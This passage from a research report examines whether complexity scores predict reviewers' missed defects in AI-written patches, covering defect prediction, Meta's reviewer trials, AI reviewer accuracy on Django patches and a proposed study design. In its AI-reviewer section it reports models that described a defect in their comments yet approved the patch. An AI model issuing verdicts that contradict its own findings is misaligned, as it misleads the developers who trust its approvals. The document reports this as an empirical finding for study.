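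The number of files in a patch wasn't a simple guide either. The share of files with a later bug fix was above 60% for patches of two or three files, 35% for patches of ten, and above 59% for patches of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small patches give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that developers often make small patches to files that already have problems. Each additional file in a patch reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by 8.7%, so reviewers seem to comment on a smaller share of the files in larger patches.

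A file's position within a patch can't be used to rank patches. But a team can change the order of the files, for example by showing those with the highest complexity scores first. Moving one file forward moves another back, so this would help only if the files with the highest scores were the ones in which reviewers would otherwise miss the most defects.

### Bug history

Just-in-time defect prediction trains a model on a project's past changes to estimate the risk that a new change will later need a fix. The model uses features such as the size of the change, the author's experience and the words in the code. A defect that a reviewer catches before merging leaves no later fix, so a model trained on reviewed changes learns escape probability, the chance that a change contains a defect and the reviewer misses it. This probability doesn't distinguish a patch that is likely to contain an obvious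 defect from one that is unlikely to contain a defect but would hide it well. A complexity score could help separate the two if it predicted misses.

In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested JITLine, a leading model of this kind, on the open-source projects Qt and Apache Commons Lang. Of the changes it flagged, 49% in Qt and 30% in Commons Lang had introduced a bug, compared with 21% and 9% of all changes. But it flagged only 17% and 12% of the changes that introduced bugs. Its AUC for separating these changes from the rest was 0.75 for Qt and 0.82 for Commons Lang.

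The researchers decided against JITLine partly because they wanted no more than 10% of its warnings to be false. A ranking can tolerate more errors than that, since someone will review the patches anyway. They built a tool called Gherald instead, which shows reviewers separate risk scores for a patch's author, files and methods. An author's risk is high if they have made few changes to the project, have done little recently or don't know the files in question. The risk of a file or method is:

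risk = log(changes + 2) × (bugs + 1) ÷ (changes − bugs + 1)

Both counts give more weight to recent events. If the weighted counts for the online shop's refund file are ten changes and four bugs, its risk is almost eight times that of a file with ten changes and no bugs. Gherald would draw attention to the refund patch, even though the patch lowered the complexity score of the function it changed.

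To test Gherald, the researchers had 48 participants each review three small patches from Apache Commons Lang, two with known defects and one without. The 26 participants who saw the risk scores found an average of 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for the 22 who didn't. Half of those who saw the scores found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 who didn't.

This is direct but fairly weak evidence that showing people a risk score can reduce misses. Yu and colleagues planned for 106 participants but kept only 48 of the 90 who finished, excluding the rest for reasons such as not fully understanding the code. The result was significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.03), but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06.

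No group saw meaningless scores, so it is unclear whether Gherald's information helped people decide where to look or whether any warning would have made them look harder. If any warning has that effect, showing complexity scores could reduce misses even if the scores ranked the patches badly.

The author's experience score may not work for AI agents. An agent that has submitted hundreds of patches would look like one of the project's most experienced developers, even if it starts each task with no memory of the others. A file's bug history is more likely to remain useful, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the new patch.

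### Sending risky patches to better-qualified reviewers

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials at Meta. Meta scores patches with a language model trained on the company's past changes. The model uses a patch's code and description to estimate the chance that the patch will cause an incident in a live service. Incidents come from defects that got past review, so this score is also closer to escape probability than to miss probability.

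The first trial covered the riskiest 5% of patches over five weeks, or 15,794 patches. The system assigned an additional, recommended reviewer to a random half of them. Authors who tried to merge without approval from this reviewer or another highly recommended one saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

In that half, reviewers wrote 6.2% more comments, authors abandoned 13.1% more patches, and 9.6% more patches ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%.

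None of these outcomes is a defect count. The lower risk scores came from the same model that had selected the patches, and authors could avoid the extra approval by reworking a patch until its score fell. Reviewers' reading time rose by only about 1%, so they can't have read the patches much more thoroughly on average. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that these improvements may not lead to fewer incidents.

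The second trial tested whether the choice of reviewer mattered. Over two weeks, each of 5,372 patches from the riskiest 2.5% got an extra reviewer. For half of them, the system chose the reviewer with its existing method, which predicts who is likely to respond. For the other half, it used a new method that gives more weight to experience with the changed files and to past work with the author.

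Reviewers chosen by the new method commented 9.9% more and approved 7.8% more patches, and reading time rose by 10.8%. The total number of comments and the final risk scores didn't change significantly. More approvals aren't necessarily an improvement, since a reviewer may approve a patch after missing its defect.

The trials suggest that a large company can act on a ranking without slowing development much. But Meta's model already takes the code as input, so it may have learned whatever a complexity score measures. Adding the score would help only if it contained information the model hadn't learned from the code.

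### What an AI reviewer misses

An AI reviewer's verdict mainly signals how likely a patch is to be defective. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three models 90 AI-written patches to Django, all of which had passed their original tests. The researchers ran stricter tests, checked the results, and classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. The models could read the project and run code but couldn't see the stricter tests.

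| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 |

Every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches, but the verdicts are informative. The researchers estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. At that rate, a patch that Opus rejects at high effort has about a 66% chance of being wrong, compared with about 9% for one it accepts. The 66% is uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms. The AUC for separating wrong patches from correct ones is 0.74.

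The models may be better than the table suggests. According to a further check by Opus, the stricter test may check for something that the issue doesn't require in the case of 32 of the wrong patches. In the six cases where the issue clearly did require it, Opus at high effort accepted only one wrong patch. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses AI reviewers, so they have an interest in how useful such reviewers appear.

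A team that looked only at the verdicts would also lose information. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its comments but passed the patch anyway. A person who read those comments might have rejected the patch.

An AI reviewer's verdict may also help predict human misses, depending on whether people and models overlook the same defects. Suppose a person misses 40% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 45%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 18% of the defects, and the AI's approval doesn't help predict whether the person will miss a remaining defect. If the AI misses every defect that the person misses, both miss 40%. The AI's approval would then suggest that any remaining defect is hard to see, but the AI would catch no defects that the person would miss.

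The three models tend to miss the same defects. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Both rejected 22 of the same patches, compared with about 14 if their misses were unrelated. Across all the settings, the patch under review explained 56% of the variation in what the models caught, while the model and effort setting explained 5%. But all three models come from Anthropic and probably share much of their training.

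Shen and colleagues had no human reviewers, so their results can't show whether people would struggle with the same patches. People would probably miss some of the same defects, because an issue that leaves out a requirement can mislead them as easily as a model. Other misses may be specific to models. Opus could often write Django's official fix from memory when shown only the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce that fix completely and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. It may have compared these patches with the fix it remembered instead of checking them against the issue, and a person who had never seen the fix couldn't make that comparison.

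Complexity could make people and models miss the same defects if it makes code harder for both to understand. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) tested how well two older models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama-7b, could predict what 300 Python functions would return. It grouped the functions by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. From the simplest group to the most complex, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 94% to 53% and CodeLlama's from 87% to 47%.

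The models also answered questions about 60 of the functions, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 75% and from 90% to 60%. They did worst on questions about edge cases.

Cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth, the number of decision points and Halstead's volume all had rank correlations between −0.33 and −0.43 with correct predictions. The meta-analysis by Muñoz Barón and colleagues found a much weaker relation to correct answers in people, but it used a different metric, different tasks and mostly simple code.

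Complexity may not cause the models' mistakes either. All the functions in the most complex group came from two collections of harder tasks, and all those in the simplest group came from three other collections. Esfahani and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that traditional metrics may not fully capture what is difficult for models once code length is taken into account.

The models had to answer without working through the steps or running the code. A current AI reviewer can run a function instead of predicting its output, so complexity may hinder it less than it hinders a person with little time. If so, the AI's misses would be a poor guide to what people miss in complex code.

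## How accurate a complexity ranking could be, and how to test it

A ranking only has to put patches in the right order, so one way to measure its accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly. A pair is ordered correctly if the patch with the higher complexity score is also the one in which a reviewer is more likely to miss a defect. Random scores would order about 50% of pairs correctly.

### What the known correlations imply

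If complexity and difficulty both follow bell curves (strictly, if they have a joint normal distribution) and their correlation is r, the share is:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The formula uses the arcsine in radians and follows from Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives as Kendall's correlation = (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(r). If there are no ties, Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so halving it and adding one half gives the share in the right order. For example, a Kendall's correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order and 40% are in the wrong order. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) credit Dunlap with extending this kind of conversion to correlations in 1994.

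In the meta-analysis by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, cognitive complexity had a correlation of 0.54 with reading time and −0.13 with correct answers. The negative correlation means that readers did slightly worse on complex code. The table uses 0.13, without the minus sign.

| Correlation between score and difficulty | Pairs in the right order | Share of the hardest fifth of patches that the ranking puts in its top fifth |
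|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.13 | 54% | 25% |
| 0.54 | 68% | 46% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The lower figure is more relevant to missed defects. Suppose a team has fifty patches and can give ten of them extra attention. With a correlation of 0.13, the ten highest-scoring patches would include about 2.5 of the ten hardest, while ten chosen at random would include about 2.

Real complexity scores don't follow a bell curve. This matters more for the last column than for the middle one, which is close to what Muñoz Barón and colleagues measured because the formula largely reverses their conversion of rank correlations to Pearson's scale. Tied scores are a problem for both columns.

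These percentages are only a rough guide to code review. The correlation with correct answers ranged from −0.52 to 0.57 between experiments, so the ranking would have ordered about 67% of pairs correctly in one experiment and 31% in another. The correlations also come from averages over many readers, few of whom were looking for defects.

Even a perfect ranking couldn't predict every miss. Suppose the chance that a reviewer misses the defect is 20% for half of the patches and 60% for the other half. A score that separated the two halves perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.71, because reviewers sometimes miss easy defects and catch hard ones. In this example, a complexity score with an AUC of 0.6 would be about halfway from chance to the best possible result.

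### How mixing human-written and AI-written patches can reverse the result

A team could try to measure the accuracy directly by scoring all its past patches and checking which defects its reviewers missed. If it doesn't separate human-written patches from AI-written ones, the result can be badly misleading. In this invented example, each source has 100 defects:

| | Defects missed in simple patches | Defects missed in complex patches |
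|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 2 of 10 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| AI-written | 54 of 90 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Both together | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

Suppose reviewers miss more defects in complex patches than in simple ones, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The combined figures could still show more missed defects in simple patches, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. This can happen if most of the simple patches are AI-written and reviewers miss more defects in AI-written patches at either level of complexity. Cotroneo and colleagues did find that AI models wrote simpler code than people, but the difference in miss rates between AI-written and human-written patches is invented for this example.

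The combined figures are correct. If the team ranked all these patches in one queue by complexity alone, the ranking would do worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.44. But it would be a mistake to conclude that complexity makes defects easier to catch. A team that knows whether a human or an AI wrote each patch should put the complex AI-written patches first, then the simple AI-written ones, the complex human-written ones and finally the simple human-written ones.

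Mixing sources can also produce a spurious correlation. If an agent's patches were unusually complex and reviewers missed more of the defects in them for another reason, such as missing explanations, complexity would appear to predict misses even if it made no difference within either source.

### The closest existing studies

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how well complexity scores predict which defects human reviewers miss in AI-written patches. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight other studies of how people trust, check or review AI-written code, and none of them measures this. The closest is Singh's experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, but it uses a label to represent provenance, and a label can't reproduce how AI-written code itself differs from human-written code.

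Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a statistical model much like the one needed here, but mainly for AI reviewers. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and developers had found the other half later. AI models reviewed each patch without being told that it contained a bug. Yang and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate what affected the odds of catching the bug. Each increase of one standard deviation in patch size (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds by 0.59. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for those that required other information. The regression included no code-complexity metric such as cognitive complexity.

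These results suggest that AI reviewers would be a poor substitute for people in a study of complexity, though a cheaper one. Compared with AI reviewers, people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and relatively worse at catching severe bugs. AI reviewers also had about half the odds of catching a bug in a bug-fixing patch as in one that added a feature. By contrast, Paul and colleagues found that human reviewers in Chromium OS were more likely to catch security defects in bug fixes.

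Yang and colleagues selected the 1,000 bugs so that human reviewers had caught exactly half of them, which means this figure can't be used to estimate the probability of a miss. The Chromium OS study has the same limitation. Selecting cases by their outcome can still give valid odds ratios, but to measure how often reviewers miss defects, researchers have to give patches with known defects to several reviewers and count the misses.

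### Choosing the patches

The study should use real defects from current agents, because planted ones may not resemble the mistakes agents make. One source is *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which traces later fixes to agents' merged pull requests and compares them with a human baseline. Later fixes reveal only defects that were merged, so the study should also include defects that reviewers caught and defects that stricter tests exposed. Some merged defects may also have had no human reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review.

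Researchers then have to confirm that each patch contains a defect. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-generated patches, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). Patches labeled correct need checking too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examines the same AI reviews of Django patches as Shen and colleagues did. The AI reviewers rejected supposedly correct patches 27 times, and in 24 of these cases they had pointed out a real defect. The official fix often had the same defect, or the defect was outside the scope of the issue.

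A study could sensibly count a defect only if a test demonstrates it and two people who know the project agree that it is a defect. This would exclude some of the most debatable defects, which reviewers may also be more likely to miss. If so, the study would underestimate how often reviewers miss defects in practice.

Each AI-written patch should have a human-written counterpart with the same type of defect. In Chromium OS, the share of known defects that reviewers missed ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the type, so even a small difference in the mix of defect types could look like an effect of AI authorship. Researchers could classify security defects with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and other defects with a similar system. They should also match the patches by programming language, approximate size and whether the defect is visible in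 the diff. Both the AI-written and human-written sets need simple and complex patches to allow a comparison.

A team doesn't know what type of defect a patch contains before someone reviews it, so researchers should run the analysis both with and without defect type as a variable. If complexity predicts misses only because complex patches contain more of the subtle types of defect, it could still be useful for ranking, but it might stop working when a new agent makes different mistakes.

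Before anyone reviews a patch, the researchers should publish the metric they will use, the tool that calculates it and how they will combine the scores when a patch changes several functions. For example, they could choose cognitive complexity and score each patch by its highest-scoring changed function. They can test other methods, but should report these as exploratory.

### Running the reviews

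A feasible study might have 400 defective patches, 200 from each source, with five reviewers for each patch. If every reviewer reads five defective patches and five sound ones, the study needs 400 reviewers, close to the 385 in Singh's experiment. Including sound patches keeps reviewers from assuming that every patch has a defect and lets researchers count false alarms. Half is still an unusually high share of defective patches, so reviewers may be more alert than they would be at work.

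Reviewers need a time limit because they might otherwise make up for complexity by reading for longer. Iannone and colleagues allowed 75 minutes for eight security patches. The same limit for ten small patches would allow an average of 7.5 minutes each, slightly less than the 8.5 minutes reviewers in the jEdit experiment spent on a 31-line patch. The limit should apply to the whole session rather than to each patch, so that reviewers can hurry through code that looks simple and spend longer on code that looks hard. A session this short could not include patches of several hundred lines, which would need a separate study.

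The label should be independent of who wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, people had written all the code, including the code labelled as AI-written. In the new study, a computer could randomly label both human-written and AI-written patches as "human" or "AI". This would show whether reviewers respond to the label, to the code or to both.

A reviewer catches a defect only by identifying it. If the defect is a missing check, a reviewer who rejects the patch because of a badly chosen name has still missed it. Two judges who don't know the patch's source or complexity score should decide whether each review comment describes the defect.

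### The statistical model

The researchers could analyse the results with a logistic regression that includes every review of a defective patch:

log-odds of a miss = a + b·C + c·A + d·(C × A) + e·S + f·(S × A) + defect type + reviewer + patch

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. C is the complexity score, S is the patch's size, and A is 1 for an AI-written patch and 0 for a human-written one. The other terms work as follows:

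- **b** is the effect of one point of complexity in human-written patches, and **b + d** is the effect in AI-written ones. If d is zero, complexity has the same effect in both.
- **c** allows reviewers to miss more or fewer defects in AI-written patches, apart from the effects of complexity and size.
- **e** and **f** do for size what b and d do for complexity.
- The **reviewer** term allows for some people missing more defects than others, and the **patch** term allows for some defects being harder to find for reasons that the model doesn't measure.

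The reviewer and patch terms are random effects, so the model treats the people and patches in the study as samples from larger groups. Without the patch term, five reviews of the same defect would count as reviews of five different defects, and the results would look more precise than they are.

In the invented example with 200 defects, the odds of a miss are 2.67 times as high for complex patches as for simple ones in both sources. If C is 1 for complex patches and 0 for simple ones, b is 0.98, d is 0 and c is 1.79 (leaving out size and the other terms). Leaving out the terms for AI authorship would give an odds ratio of 0.62 for complexity, which wrongly implies that complexity lowers the odds of a miss.

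### Why more reviewers can't replace more patches

Suppose almost every reviewer misses a defect in a simple patch because finding it requires knowing an obscure business rule. Adding another hundred reviewers would show very precisely how hard that defect is to find, but not whether defects in simple patches are usually that hard to find.

The following table estimates how precisely a study could measure the difference in miss rates between simple and complex patches from one source. It assumes that half the patches are simple, that reviewers miss 40% of defects on average, and that the chance of a miss varies among patches of similar complexity with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It leaves out differences between reviewers, which mostly cancel if each reviewer reads both kinds of patch.

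| Patches | Reviewers per patch | Total reviews | 95% margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±21 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±18 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±14 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±7 points |

With 20 patches, even an unlimited number of reviewers would leave a margin of error of about 17.5 points. A study of 200 patches with one reviewer each would have a smaller margin. Several reviewers per patch would still help researchers estimate how much miss probability varies between patches, and therefore the highest AUC any score could achieve.

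The real margins depend on how much reviewers and patches vary, so the researchers should first run a pilot study to estimate that variation. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains how to use such estimates to calculate how many participants and items (here, reviewers and patches) an experiment needs.

The number of agents also matters. If all 200 AI-written patches came from one agent, the study could give a precise answer about that agent but little evidence about others. Five or six agents would be better, though still too few to support a general claim about AI-written code.

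### Which results would show transfer

The complexity ranking has to be more accurate than a ranking by patch size, because size can account for most of an apparent difference in code quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube to count the new code-quality problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. The agents seemed to differ, but most of the difference disappeared after adjusting for the number of changed lines.

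The researchers should therefore fit two rankings to the human-written patches, one using size alone and the other using size and complexity. They can then apply both to the AI-written patches without changing the weights and compare the two AUCs. They should decide beforehand what increase in AUC would be worth having, such as 0.03.

| Result | Effect of complexity in AI-written patches | Improvement over size alone |
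|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Similar to its effect in human-written patches | Large enough to be useful, with the original weights |
| Partial transfer | In the same direction, but weaker or limited to some types of defect | Smaller, or useful only with new weights |
| Failure | Close to zero or reversed | None, or the ranking gets worse |

These categories apply only if complexity predicts misses in the human-written patches better than patch size does. Otherwise, the study has found no useful relation that could transfer to AI-written ones.

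The complexity ranking could still put AI-written patches in the right order even if their overall miss rate were higher, so that wouldn't count as failure.

Transfer might be partial because complexity predicts misses for some types of defect, such as logic errors, but not for others, such as missing checks. The overall figures wouldn't show this. A team couldn't apply a separate ranking to each type of defect, because it wouldn't know the type in advance. It could still use complexity to choose which patches to read slowly for logic errors, and use a checklist to look for missing checks in every patch.

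The researchers also shouldn't treat the lack of a clear difference between complexity's effects in human-written and AI-written patches as evidence of transfer. With the 400 patches and 2,000 reviews of defective patches described above, the margin of error is about 8 points for the effect within each source, but about 11 points for the difference between the two effects. Suppose reviewers miss 20 points more defects in complex patches than in simple ones, whoever wrote them. The study would clearly detect an effect in AI-written patches, but it couldn't quite rule out that the effect is only half as large there as in human-written ones. If the true effect is 5 points, the study probably wouldn't detect it in either source.

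A positive result would need repeating with new patches as well as new reviewers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this for psychology experiments, because a result may depend on quirks of the original materials. Tools that judge whether machine-generated patches are correct have had this problem. Wu and colleagues describe a test of nine such tools on 1,988 patches from a repair program called PraPR. In that test, the tools that relied on similarity or machine learning became less accurate. A complexity ranking could also become less accurate when a team switches to a new agent, so the team should keep checking it against the defects its reviewers catch and miss.
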